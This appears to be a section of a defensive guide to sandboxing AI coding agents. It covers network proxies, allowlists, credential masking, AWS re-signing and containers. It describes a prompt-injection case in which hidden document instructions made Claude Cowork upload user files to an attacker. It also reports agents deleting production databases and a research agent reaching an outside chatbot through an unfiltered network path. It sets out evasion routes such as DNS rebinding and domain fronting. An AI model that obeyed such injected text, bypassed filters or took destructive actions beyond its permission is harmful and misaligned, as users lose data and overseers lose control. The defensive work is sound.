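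A developer can sometimes keep a tool inside the sandbox by using it differently. For example, Git can't fetch or push over SSH from Claude Code's sandbox on macOS, but it can if the project switches to HTTPS. Git then needs an HTTPS credential, such as a GitHub access token, inside the sandbox.

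## How can network access be limited without stopping the work?

A coding agent needs the network for ordinary work. It sends prompts to a model, npm downloads packages from a registry, and git fetches code from a host such as GitHub. Any of those connections could also carry a stolen key. ChainDrop, for example, downloaded a tool from GitHub and could upload stolen data there.

Joos and Pradel point out that the kernel can't distinguish a package installation from an upload to an attacker's server, because both appear as encrypted connections to some address on port 443. The kernel therefore allows sandboxed commands to connect only to the sandbox proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and allows or refuses each connection based on the requested host.

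Sandboxed commands rarely need to contact the model. Claude Code contacts the model from outside its sandbox, so a developer can leave the model's address off the allowlist. If the sandbox contains the whole agent, the allowlist has to include that address.

### One connection, step by step

When an agent runs `npm install` in Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, the command has no direct route to the network. Claude Code sets environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` to direct programs to a proxy. npm follows these settings and requests a tunnel to `registry.npmjs.org`, and the proxy checks that name against its lists of allowed and denied domains.

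If the name is on the allowlist, the proxy looks up its address, checks that the address isn't local, and connects. npm and the registry then set up TLS, the encryption used for secure web traffic, and the proxy passes along data it can't read.

If a hostname is on neither list, the command normally waits while the developer decides. According to Anthropic, a plain "Yes" permits the host for the rest of the session, and another option saves the permission for later sessions. A malicious install script also has to go through the proxy, so if it tried to contact the attacker's domain, the developer would get a prompt naming a host they had probably never seen. With the `strictAllowlist` setting, the proxy blocks unlisted hosts without prompting.

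But if the user has turned off permission checks, Claude Code also allows unlisted hosts unless the developer or an administrator has locked the list. The sandbox may then put almost no limit on network access, even when it is on.

Network access in Codex is off by default, and the setting that turns it on gives commands unrestricted access. The proxy is a separate feature, `network_proxy`, which is also off by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the proxy does nothing while network access is off. A developer who wants to permit only the npm registry has to turn on both network access and the proxy, then add the registry to the allowlist.

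Permissions apply to hosts because there are too many connections to judge one by one. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox and a demonstration in which seven commands made 39 connections, although they did little more than install two tools and try a few destinations.

### Tools that ignore the proxy

Programs follow the proxy variables only by convention. Tools such as curl, npm and git over HTTPS use them, but plain `ssh` and most database drivers try to connect directly and fail. Anything that doesn't use TCP also fails, including `ping` and HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol. Malware can't get around the proxy by ignoring the variables, because the proxy is the only route out.

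The error message usually shows what went wrong. If the proxy refused the host, the tool receives a 403 response, and adding the host to the allowlist fixes the problem. A message such as "Network is unreachable", or an error looking up the hostname, suggests that the tool never used the proxy, so changing the allowlist won't help. The developer can then look for a way to do the same job over HTTPS or run that command outside the sandbox, where it has no network limits. Anthropic's example excludes a single script from the sandbox and requires approval for every run, because the agent could have edited the script since the last run.

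Agents also need to be told why a connection failed. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training a model through reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that refuses blocked connections immediately, so that tools don't hang, and gives a reason. Claude Code adds the name of the blocked host to the command's output.

### Local and cloud-metadata addresses

The sandbox proxy can reach services that the sandboxed command can't. A domain's owner can point it at any address, including 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses to connect to itself. A proxy that doesn't check the address could therefore connect a command to a database or debugger on the developer's machine, and many of these accept local connections without a password. On a cloud machine, the address 169.254.169.254 leads to a metadata service, which can give temporary cloud credentials to a program that requests them.

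Claude Code's proxy blocks connections to a permitted name if it resolves only to addresses like these. Versions before 2.1.284 connected to whatever address the name resolved to. The check doesn't apply to connections that go through a company's own proxy, because that proxy looks up the name.

An attacker who controls a domain could also change its address between the check and the connection, an attack called DNS rebinding. OpenAI describes Codex's check as "best-effort" and recommends additional lower-level controls for anyone who expects hostile DNS. Ghosh's proxy avoids the problem by connecting to the same address it checked. It also looks up an unlisted name only after someone has approved the host, because an attacker can put data in the name, and the lookup sends that name to servers the domain's owner may control.

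Joos and Pradel's proxy design permits local connections because they never leave the development environment and so can't carry data out. Although the connection itself stays local, Anthropic warns that a local service without authentication could act outside the sandbox on behalf of the command that connects to it. On Linux, Claude Code gives each command a private local network, so a test can start a web server and connect to it but can't connect directly to the developer's database. On macOS, the setting that permits local connections opens every local port.

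### Checking names or reading the traffic

A proxy that checks only hostnames relies on the name the command supplies. Many websites share the same large hosting providers, so a malicious program can sometimes name a permitted site while sending its request to another site at the same provider, a technique called domain fronting. Ghosh's proxy also checks the name at the start of the TLS connection, which stops one form of domain fronting, but the encrypted request could still contain a different name.

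To see that request, the proxy has to terminate TLS. It presents its own certificate to the sandboxed program, which must trust the authority that issued it. The proxy then decrypts the request and can see the method (such as GET to retrieve data or POST to submit it), the full web address and the contents. It applies its rules and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server.

Rules can then be much narrower. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* matches requests by host, path and method. *Aegis OS* gives the example of a GitHub token that commands may use for one company's repositories but not to publish a gist (a shared snippet of text). A hostname rule can't allow one and block the other because both use `api.github.com`.

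Allowing only HTTP methods meant for reading is simpler but less reliable. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) describes a mode that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. The mode also turns off SOCKS5, a more general proxy protocol, because the proxy can't inspect SOCKS5 traffic. This prevents ordinary uploads, but a GET request can still carry a key in its URL. The rule can also block a harmless clone, because Git uses POST when it downloads code over HTTPS.

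A proxy that decrypts TLS traffic can read the passwords, tokens and private source code in it. If the proxy logs whole requests, the log will contain these secrets too. Anyone who steals the signing key of the proxy's certificate authority could also impersonate websites to programs that trust that authority. Ghosh reduces these risks by giving each sandbox its own authority, valid only for certain hosts, and by leaving most encrypted traffic unread by default.

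Some tools won't work with such a proxy because they pin a certificate, which means they accept only the one they expect and reject the proxy's. Connections that Ghosh's proxy inspects can use only HTTP/1.1, an older version of the web's protocol. More inspection also means more code that could contain mistakes. Automated tests of Ghosh's system with malformed input found nine flaws, six of them in the proxy. The most serious could have sent a real secret to the wrong site. Ghosh has fixed all nine.

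Claude Code's built-in proxy has an experimental feature that terminates TLS so it can substitute secrets, but it doesn't filter the contents of the traffic. A developer who wants filtering has to supply another proxy and recreate Claude Code's allowlist, approval prompts and local-address check there, because they don't apply to traffic through it. A badly configured replacement can be weaker than the hostname check.

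### How Claude Cowork leaked files

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. Its first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and the allowlist included `api.anthropic.com` because the agent had to reach its model. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated a leak two days after Cowork's release. Hidden instructions in a document caused Claude to upload a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the upload didn't require anyone's approval.

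PromptArmor first used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted prompt injection better, but PromptArmor also got it to leak customer records, this time through a malicious integration guide that someone building an AI tool might upload. It said Anthropic already knew about the same weakness in Claude's chat product and hadn't fixed it.

The proxy allowed the traffic because its destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy inside the virtual machine that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests carrying that session's token. Anthropic says its servers couldn't make this check because a Cowork request looks the same as one from any other customer.

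Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant". Allowing access to a host also allows access to every function it offers, including those the developer has never used.

| Permitted host | What the work needs | What else it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| `api.anthropic.com` | Replies from the model | Uploading files to another customer's account |
| `github.com` and `api.github.com` | Fetching source code and releases | Creating public repositories, comments and gists |
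| `registry.npmjs.org` | Downloading packages | Publishing packages that contain other people's data |
| `proxy.golang.org` | Downloading libraries for the Go language | Sending a request on to another host |

Requiring the user's own token for GitHub wouldn't be enough, because ChainDrop could use that token to put stolen data in a new public repository. A proxy would have to block the creation of repositories and gists, and to do that it would have to read the traffic.

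A hostname rule can sometimes allow package downloads while blocking uploads. PyPI serves Python packages from `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org` but receives new ones at `upload.pypi.org`, so a developer can allow the first two hosts and block the third. npm uses the same host for both, so a hostname rule can't separate them. The last row of the table comes from Ghosh, who notes that Go's package service fetches code from whatever host a request names and could therefore relay data to an attacker.

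### Long lists and short ones

Ready-made allowlists have to suit many projects, so they permit far more than any one project needs. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents in restricted environments, used a fixed list of 205 domains adapted from the default for Claude Code's web version. The list included `gist.github.com`, where an attacker could collect data. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex offers a "Common dependencies" list of about 70 domains, including `google.com`, `microsoft.com` and `github.com`, which is reproduced in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* warns that researchers have demonstrated ways to steal data through this list.

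A developer can build a shorter allowlist by recording which hosts a project uses. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* has an audit mode, which logs the connections it would have refused but lets them through. Malware can therefore send out data during the audit, and its destination then appears in the log next to the legitimate hosts. For this reason, the audit should run in an environment without real credentials, and someone should review the log before copying its hosts into the allowlist.

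GitHub's cloud coding agent provides similar information while blocking the connection. According to GitHub's *Customize the firewall*, a blocked request adds a warning to the proposed code change, showing the address and the command that tried to reach it. This helps a reviewer decide whether to allow the host. A request to an unfamiliar domain during a package installation is also a sign that the package may be malicious.

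In Claude Code, a developer who allows the agent's web-fetching tool to visit a documentation site also allows sandboxed commands to connect there, which can lengthen the sandbox's allowlist by accident. This matters little if the site is a static manual, but a lot if anyone can post on it. The allowlist doesn't restrict the web-fetching tool, so adding a site to it doesn't change what the tool can visit.

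### A private package mirror

A company can run a package mirror, a server that stores copies of packages for its developers, so that the sandbox needs to reach only the mirror instead of the public registry. The mirror can allow downloads and refuse uploads. The company can also hold back new releases for a few days or offer only reviewed packages.

Many mirrors fetch a package from the public registry when someone first requests it. They still let the company control new releases, but a command could leak a small amount of data by putting it in the name of a requested package, which the mirror passes to the registry. The attacker would need some way to see the requests. A mirror that holds a fixed set of packages and never forwards requests prevents this leak but takes more work to maintain.

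Rules on local addresses can block access to a company mirror, because company servers often have private addresses, such as those starting with 10. Claude Code permits these once the mirror's name is on the allowlist. Codex blocks a name that resolves to a private address even if the name is on its list, so the developer must allow either the exact address or private networks more widely. Allowing the exact address is safer, because the wider setting may expose other internal services to an install script.

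### Permission for one command

Most allowlists apply to every command in a session, so the test suite can contact the package registry even though only `npm install` needs it. When Claude Code's sandbox and auto mode are both on, Claude lists the extra hosts each command needs, and the classifier reviews that list along with the command. Permission to contact those hosts ends when the command finishes. Hosts on the denied list stay blocked, and a locked allowlist prevents these temporary additions.

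This would stop a malicious library loaded by the tests from using the registry. A package's install script could still use the registry, because it inherits npm's permissions. The list also depends on accurate review, because the classifier has to detect a harmful host if Claude follows hostile text and asks for one.

### Download first, then work offline

A stricter arrangement is to download everything the project needs and then disconnect. OpenAI does this for Codex's cloud tasks, where setup scripts have full internet access but the agent works offline unless the user allows access. OpenAI also removes the secrets configured for the task before the agent starts. If the agent later follows instructions in hostile text, its commands can't steal those secrets or upload anything.

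The arrangement protects less well against a malicious package, because packages are installed during setup, when both the secrets and an unrestricted connection are available. ChainDrop needed only those two things. An install script could steal the secrets before the offline work begins.

A developer can download a project's dependencies before running any of their code. With npm, `npm ci --ignore-scripts` downloads the exact versions in the lockfile without running their install scripts. The developer can then disconnect the sandbox from the network and use `npm rebuild` to run the scripts that the project needs. Scripts that compile code may work offline, but those that download a prebuilt program will fail. The agent's edits and any tests that don't use an online service can then proceed offline.

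The switch to offline work must also end existing connections. Otherwise, a process that opened a tunnel during setup could keep using it. The system in *Avalon-M1* closes every connection made under the old rules before it lets the agent run its first command.

An agent working offline will have to go online again when it needs a new library. Malware could save a stolen key in the workspace and send it then, or the developer might push the file containing the key to GitHub without noticing. Offline work therefore still needs file rules that keep credentials out of reach.

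### What network limits can't prevent

A permitted connection can still bring in malicious content. The npm registry delivered ChainDrop through the same host as every legitimate package, and a trusted code host can serve an issue containing a prompt injection. Codex searches a stored index by default, which reduces its exposure to live web pages, but OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

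A filter also restricts traffic only on the network paths it covers. According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through a path that its filter did not cover. GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall* warns that the firewall applies only to processes the agent starts.

Even a proxy that reads every request can miss stolen data sent to an approved host. *Aegis OS* scans web addresses and the first 64 KiB of each request for known secrets and for text that looks like a private key or an access token. This should catch an agent that carelessly pastes a key into a GitHub comment. It is much less likely to catch a worm such as ChainDrop, which encrypts the stolen data first. An attacker can also split a key across several ordinary-looking requests. A private key is only a few kilobytes long, so a limit on traffic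 volume strict enough to stop the theft would probably also break `npm install`.

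## How can an agent use a credential it cannot read?

A malicious command can't copy a credential that never enters its sandbox. But the agent may still need the access the credential gives. To open a pull request, for example, a command has to authenticate to GitHub on the developer's behalf, normally by sending a token.

A developer has four main options, listed from the strongest protection against copying to the weakest: remove the secret from the machine, block sandboxed commands from reading it, mask it, or give the sandbox a short-lived token with narrow rights. A developer can also combine them. For example, a masked token should usually be short-lived and have narrow rights, because masking doesn't reduce what the token can do.

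### Removing or blocking the secret

Many credentials on a workstation are irrelevant to the agent's task. Running a test suite doesn't require a publishing token, and a maintainer who uses trusted publishing doesn't need to keep one on the workstation. Revoking the token also prevents malware outside the sandbox, such as a malicious editor extension, from using it.

A sandbox can withhold a credential from the agent while leaving it available for the developer's other work. In Claude Code, a `deny` entry can block sandboxed commands from reading a file or remove an environment variable before each command starts. According to Anthropic, any settings file can add a `deny` entry, and no other file can cancel it. These entries apply only to sandboxed commands, but a separate setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, strips credentials from the environment of other processes that Claude Code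 starts.

Blocking a credential also breaks every command that needs it, which may tempt a developer to run those commands outside the sandbox. Masking avoids this problem for many web services.

### Masking a GitHub token, step by step

Suppose a developer keeps a GitHub token in the variable `GH_TOKEN` and wants sandboxed commands to use it only with GitHub's API. The developer could put this in Claude Code's user settings:

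```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["api.github.com"],
      "tlsTerminate": {}
    },
    "credentials": {
      "envVars": [
        {
          "name": "GH_TOKEN",
          "mode": "mask",
          "injectHosts": ["api.github.com"]
        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The agent then uses curl to ask GitHub which account the token belongs to:

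1. Claude Code starts curl with a placeholder in `GH_TOKEN`. The placeholder is a meaningless value that lasts for one session.
2. curl puts the placeholder in the request's `Authorization` header and connects through the sandbox proxy.
3. The proxy checks that `api.github.com` is on the allowlist, decrypts the request and finds the placeholder.
4. Because `injectHosts` also names that host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to GitHub over a new encrypted connection.
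5. GitHub accepts the token, and the proxy passes the reply back to curl.

Ghosh demonstrated a similar design with a real GitHub token. Printing the variable inside the sandbox showed only a placeholder, but a request that used the placeholder returned the account's details. Malware that copied the environment variables would get only the placeholder, which is useless on the attacker's computer.

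The proxy has to terminate TLS because the header is encrypted. If the developer forgets to turn on TLS termination, GitHub receives the placeholder and rejects it, so the command fails but the token doesn't leak. By default, Claude Code doesn't substitute secrets in unencrypted HTTP requests, where the token would cross the network in readable form and nothing would prove the server's identity.

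The proxy should also limit where in a request it substitutes the real token. If it replaced the placeholder everywhere, a command could put the placeholder in a public comment and the proxy would publish the token. Ghosh's proxy substitutes a secret in only one header and blocks the placeholder elsewhere in traffic it reads. Docker's *Manage credentials*, the guide for a product that runs coding agents in isolated environments, describes a similar restriction for custom secrets. For built-in services such as GitHub, Docker's proxy overwrites the whole authentication header. Overwriting the header also helps with tools such as git, which encodes its HTTPS login in a way that would hide a placeholder from a simple text search.

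The secret can also come back in a reply, for instance if a server's error message repeats the request's headers. Docker and Ghosh both search replies for the secret, including in several common encodings, and hide it. Docker warns that this can't catch everything, because a service might split the secret across separate fields. One of the flaws that Ghosh found through automated testing, and has since fixed, let replies with an unusual status code skip this check.

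Masking a file is less reliable than masking a variable. On Linux, Claude Code can give commands a copy of GitHub's login file with only the token replaced. It finds the token with a search pattern that the developer writes. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default gives a warning and leaves the real file readable. Setting `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny` blocks the file instead. On macOS, Claude Code blocks masked files instead of giving commands a masked copy, so tools that need those files fail. The developer can check a mask by asking Claude to print the file in a sandboxed command.

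### Who can authorize the substitution

A `deny` entry can only reduce access, but a mask entry lets the proxy send a real credential to a server. If a repository's settings could add mask entries, a malicious repository could list the attacker's server in `injectHosts`. Any command that sent the placeholder to that server would give the attacker the real credential.

Claude Code therefore ignores mask entries and the TLS termination setting in a repository's files. It accepts them only from the developer's user settings, an administrator or a command-line flag.

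The developer should still name the allowed hosts in the mask entry's `injectHosts`. If it is missing, the proxy can send the real token to every host in `allowedDomains`, and according to Anthropic, a project can normally add hosts to that list. This suggests that a repository could add servers that are allowed to receive the token, even though it can't create the mask.

Docker stores credential approvals outside the sandbox. When a third-party kit (a package that defines an agent's setup) requests a credential, Docker asks the developer to approve both the credential and the domains that may receive it. A request for another domain needs new approval. If nobody is there to answer, the sandbox starts without the credential.

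Docker can also fetch a secret when the proxy needs it by running a command such as `gh auth token` outside the sandbox. Docker warns developers to keep any helper program for this in a folder the sandbox can't write to. Otherwise, sandboxed code could modify the helper, which runs outside the sandbox.

### Why AWS requests are harder

Anyone who has a GitHub token can use it by sending it. AWS works differently, because the secret key never appears in the request. The tool uses the key to compute a signature, and AWS repeats the calculation to check it. In simplified form, the usual method, called SigV4, is:

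```
k1 = HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, date)
k2 = HMAC(k1, region)
k3 = HMAC(k2, service)
k4 = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")

signature = HMAC(k4, summary of the request)
```

HMAC combines a key and a message into a short code, the signature, that nobody can practically produce without the key. The message is a summary of the request, covering its time, method, path, selected headers and usually its contents. Changing any of these invalidates the signature.

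Substitution can't work for signed AWS requests, because they contain a signature that the tool computed from a placeholder, not the secret itself. Claude Code's proxy has to replace that signature with one computed from the real key. It recognizes these requests by the placeholder for the access key ID, a public identifier sent with the signature. The developer therefore has to mask both `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` and `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`. If only the secret key is masked, the proxy doesn't recognize that the request needs a new signature, and AWS rejects it.

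The proxy can't re-sign three kinds of request:

- Streaming uploads send data in pieces. In the signed form, each piece has a signature that depends on the one before, so replacing the first signature isn't enough.
- Presigned URLs contain the signature in the web address. A tool can create one without contacting AWS and pass it to another program.
- SigV4A requests use a different kind of signature, which can be valid in several AWS regions.

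By default, the proxy stops these requests when they carry a masked key's placeholder. The proxy can forward them unchanged with the `sigv4` setting, but AWS still rejects them, so the only benefit is that the developer sees AWS's own error message. A command that lists stored files may therefore work while one that uploads a file fails.

Anthropic describes re-signing for keys in environment variables. A developer who keeps AWS keys in `~/.aws/credentials` would need to load them into environment variables, mask the variables, and block access to the file.

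### SSH agents, hardware keys and keychains

An SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents) is a program that holds private keys and signs data for other programs. When git connects to a server over SSH, it sends the SSH agent a request to sign data tied to that connection. The server checks the signature against the developer's public key. The private key stays in the SSH agent, and the signature can't be reused for another connection.

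Docker can forward the developer's SSH agent into a sandbox. Commands in the sandbox can then request signatures but can't read the key. Malware can make the same requests while it can reach the SSH agent, so it could log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules allow. If it then adds the attacker's own key to the server, the attacker keeps access after the session ends.

Claude Code's sandbox makes an SSH agent awkward to use on Linux. Commands reach the agent through a Unix socket, and according to Anthropic, the Linux filter can't distinguish between sockets. A developer must allow all of them or none, and allowing all may expose the socket that controls Docker. Sandboxed git commands could instead read the key file, but then malware could copy it. On macOS, the developer can allow a single socket, but git over SSH doesn't work in the sandbox for a different reason.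 For many projects, HTTPS with a narrowly scoped token is the better choice.

A hardware security key keeps the private key on a separate device. OpenSSH supports USB security keys, and the matching file in `~/.ssh` is useless to a thief without the device. By default, a person has to touch the device for each signature, which stops malware from signing silently. But the device normally doesn't display what it is about to sign, so a developer who expects a `git push` could touch it and approve a malicious login instead.

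A keychain protects stored secrets, but a program with permission to read an item can usually copy the secret itself. Docker recommends system keychains because they control which applications have access, but on Linux, GNOME Keyring generally lets any program in the user's session read its items while it is unlocked. If the computer has no keychain service, Docker falls back to a file that any process under the developer's account can read. In either case, the store is safer from a sandboxed command if only the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, can access it.

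### Temporary cloud credentials

AWS can issue temporary credentials that last from 15 minutes to 12 hours. A request for them can include a policy that removes some of the role's usual permissions, so a developer could give an agent one hour of read access to a single storage bucket. GitHub's fine-grained tokens also have an expiry date and can be limited to chosen repositories, with separate permissions for reading and writing.

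A thief can copy a temporary credential from the sandbox and use it elsewhere until it expires. Expiry protects well against someone who finds the credential in an old log, but poorly against malware like ChainDrop, which used stolen cloud keys immediately. The login that creates temporary credentials also has to be kept out of the sandbox. AWS's command-line tool may keep such a login in `~/.aws/sso/cache`, and a thief who copies it can request new credentials after the old ones expire.

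Claude Cowork combines several of these protections. It keeps the user's credentials in the computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine a session token with fewer rights. Anthropic can cancel this token without cancelling the user's own.

| Arrangement | Could malware in the sandbox copy the key? | Could it use the key during the session? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret removed or blocked | No | No |
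| Masked token | No | Yes, with the hosts named for it |
| SSH agent | No | Yes, while it can reach the SSH agent |
| Hardware key that requires a touch | No | Only when someone touches the device |
| Keychain that sandboxed commands can query | Yes, if the keychain releases the item | Yes |
| Temporary credentials inside the sandbox | Yes, but the copy expires | Yes |

### Misusing a credential without seeing it

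The main objection to masking is that an agent can do damage with a credential it can't see. If a masked AWS key allows deleting a database, the proxy will sign the agent's request to delete it.

Agents have already destroyed data with no thief involved. In April 2026, a Cursor agent wiped the database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent had found a key in the code it was working on, and that the backups were lost too. Masking protects only the credentials that someone has listed, so it wouldn't have hidden a forgotten key in the source code.

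*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, July 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm without an attacker. Such incidents clearly happen, but the count can't show how often, and Cyera sells products for controlling agents.

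Malware can also misuse a masked credential. Suppose a developer masks an npm token that can publish packages and allows its use with the npm registry. A worm like ChainDrop could send the placeholder to the registry, and the proxy would supply the real token. The worm could then publish infected packages without learning the token. It might overlook the placeholder if it searched only for npm's usual token format, but a defender shouldn't rely on that.

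Giving the credential narrow rights is the best answer to much of this. A read-only npm token can download a company's private packages but can't publish anything, and a read-only database account can't delete tables. It is better for the service to enforce these limits than the proxy, because they then still apply if somebody steals the token. Developers also have to choose the limits deliberately. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets a sandbox call its LangSmith service without holding a key. One mode passes on all the permissions the user can delegate, while another passes on only those the user names. Both modes hide the key equally well, but the agent can do less damage in the second.

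A proxy can add limits that the service doesn't offer, such as the *Aegis OS* rule that confines a GitHub token to one company's repositories. The proxy converts each path to a standard form before applying the rule, so a disguised path can't get around it. In Zhao's test, the proxy blocked all ten attempts to misuse a token or send out secrets, including deleting an issue and posting a private key in an issue. An ordinary command sandbox with network access stopped none of them, but it had the raw token in its environment, so this result doesn't apply to a sandbox that masks the token.

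Those ten attempts also don't cover harmful requests that the rule permits. If the token has administrator rights, a rule that allows POST requests to any path under a repository could let a command add a deploy key, which is an SSH key that gives access to that repository. An attacker could thus gain lasting access without seeing the masked token. Removing administrator rights from the token would prevent this.

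Expiry limits how long a credential can be misused, but not how much damage can be done in that time. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, while the shortest AWS session lasts 15 minutes. Limiting a credential to one stage of the work can help more. For example, Docker's proxy can provide a credential during sandbox setup and stop before the agent starts. But if the agent has its own credential for the same domain, even for a different service, the proxy keeps providing the setup credential after the agent starts.

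For actions that are hard to undo, the service can require a person's approval. For example, npm's staged publishing would hold a package version uploaded by a worm until a person approves it. A GitHub repository can require a second person to review changes to its main branch. These checks are harder to get around than a prompt in the agent program, because they still apply if a command escapes the sandbox. Approval requests are also rare enough that people may read them, though a hurried maintainer could still approve a bad release.

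None of these measures can separate good requests from bad ones when both need the same rights. Anthropic notes that if hostile text has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. An agent that has to change the structure of a production database may need rights that would also let it destroy the data. The developer can have the agent test the change on a copy first, and keep backups that the agent can't delete with its credential.

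## When is a container or virtual machine worth its cost?

A process-level sandbox such as Seatbelt or bubblewrap restricts a command on the developer's own system. A container or virtual machine gives the agent a separate set of files, to which the developer adds what the work needs, and it can hold the whole agent instead of only its shell commands. A virtual machine also has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to escape the virtual machine to reach the workstation. The drawback is mostly setup, because the developer has to get tools, logins and settings working again in the new environment.

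### What the agent still shares with the workstation

| Separation | What it shares | What an attacker has to defeat | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Kernel, programs, network, files open to every account | File permissions or the kernel | Easy file sharing, existing settings and logins |
| Development container | Mounted folders and, on Linux, the kernel | The container's limits or the kernel | Setup time, some local tools |
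| Container with gVisor | Mounted folders, and the kernel at one remove | gVisor, then the kernel | Some speed and compatibility |
| MicroVM | Hardware and mounted folders | The program that runs the virtual machine, or the host kernel code that serves it | Memory, setup time, native macOS or Windows tools |
| Full virtual machine | The same as a microVM, through more simulated devices | The same, with more code to attack | More memory and disk space, slower starts |
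| Remote machine | The connection to it, and whatever the developer copies there | The remote provider's isolation, or a route back to the workstation | Offline work, local tools, control over where the code is |

If the agent runs under a separate user account, the kernel's ownership check stops its commands from opening the keys in the developer's `~/.ssh`. A separate account doesn't restrict network access, though, and the two accounts have to share the project folder, where one may be unable to access files the other created. Ghosh recommends a separate account because the program that controls Ghosh's sandboxes accepts requests from any process in its own account, so an agent with a shell in that account could approve its own network connections.

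A development container is defined in a project file, so that an editor can build the same environment for every developer. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes an example for Claude Code with a firewall that blocks unlisted hosts, and rates the setup effort as medium. On Linux, a container is a set of ordinary processes in namespaces, much like a command under bubblewrap, and isn't automatically stronger. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) notes that containers on macOS need a Linux virtual machine, which Docker Desktop or a similar program supplies. An attacker who breaks out of a container on a Mac therefore reaches that virtual machine first, and can use any Mac folders shared with it.

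gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the real one. It is an ordinary program that receives the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, making only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel. An attacker has to find a flaw in gVisor and then another in the part of the host kernel that gVisor still uses. Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes in its chat product this way, on its own servers. The extra layer slows programs that make many system calls, and installing npm packages, which means writing thousands of small files, is that kind of work.

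A microVM runs its own small Linux kernel on simulated hardware. The program that simulates the hardware is called a virtual machine monitor, and most sandbox services use Firecracker, which Amazon built. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reported a start in under 125 milliseconds and less than 5 MB of memory overhead for each machine. That excludes memory for the work itself, and Ghosh's sandboxes get 2 GiB each by default. Firecracker is small because it simulates few devices. QEMU, the monitor that many full virtual machines use, had more than 1.4 million lines of code in 2020, so a full virtual machine is not safer just because it is bigger. Its advantage is that it can run another operating system, such as a second copy of macOS for testing Mac apps.

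MicroVMs also let an agent use Docker, which doesn't work inside Claude Code's process-level sandbox. In January, Docker launched a microVM version of its Docker Sandboxes, in which an agent has its own Docker service and can install packages and run containers without touching the host (Docker, 2026).

Running the agent on a remote machine puts the workstation's files out of its reach. Anthropic's cloud sessions run in a virtual machine that the company manages, behind a default network allowlist, and a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the developer's GitHub token. These sessions need almost no setup. But malware on the remote machine could still steal the source code and any key that the developer copies over to make a test pass. If the developer forwards an SSH agent, the malware could also use the developer's keys through it.

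### A container is only as tight as its mounts

A mount makes a folder from the host visible inside a container or virtual machine. Suppose a developer starts a container with only `~/code/shop` mounted. A deployment script fails because it can't find the AWS settings, so the developer mounts `~/.aws`. Then the editor's settings are missing, so the developer mounts the whole home directory to make them and any other missing files available. A malicious package can now read the same keys it could have read on the host, without escaping the container.

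Helix's *How to Run Claude Code Safely* reports that people mount their home directories, and says the firewall provides most of the security but most setups skip it. Making the mount read-only doesn't prevent credential theft, because stealing credentials only requires reading them.

A container offers little protection if the agent inside it can access the host's container service. Developers often mount Docker's control socket so that an agent can build images or start a test database. The service has far more rights than the container, and any program that can use the socket can make it start a new container with any host folder mounted. On Linux, that gives the agent the whole machine. On macOS, it gives the agent Docker's virtual machine and every folder shared into it. Running a separate Docker service inside a microVM avoids this.

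Mounting only the project folder still exposes the project itself. Docker warns that its sandboxes change the developer's real project folder by default, so a malicious command can plant a Git hook that runs on the host when the developer later uses Git. The hook wouldn't appear in `git diff`. Starting the sandbox with `--clone` gives the agent its own copy of the project instead. Docker's sandboxes can also share a folder of agent skills, which is writable by default, so a skill altered in one sandbox can influence the agent in another.

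The same separation can cover an editor. Cursor can connect to a Docker sandbox over SSH, and its terminals and extensions then run inside the sandbox. This would have limited what an extension like the tampered one in Cursor's marketplace could do.

### SideKernel

Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Claude Code on macOS, after asking developers why they don't use sandboxes. Of 68 people who used coding agents, 26 (38%) ran them in an isolated environment, seven had stopped doing so, and 35 had never tried. The most common reason those 35 gave was that they had never considered it. The 33 current and former users complained most about setting everything up again, getting network connections to work, and sharing files.

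Prasakis recruited the respondents through professional and university contacts, and a third of them worked in security, so the true share is probably lower, as Prasakis says. The survey may also have missed some sandbox use, because seven of the 35 respondents who had "never used" an isolated environment said the sandbox built into their agent was enough. If all seven had it switched on, the share with some kind of sandbox would be 49%.

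In SideKernel's threat model, the agent is the attacker and has full control of the virtual machine. The model defines two boundaries. The south boundary, between the virtual machine and the Mac, protects the developer's files and programs. The north boundary, between the virtual machine and the rest of the world, keeps the project's data from leaving and stops the agent from attacking other people's systems.

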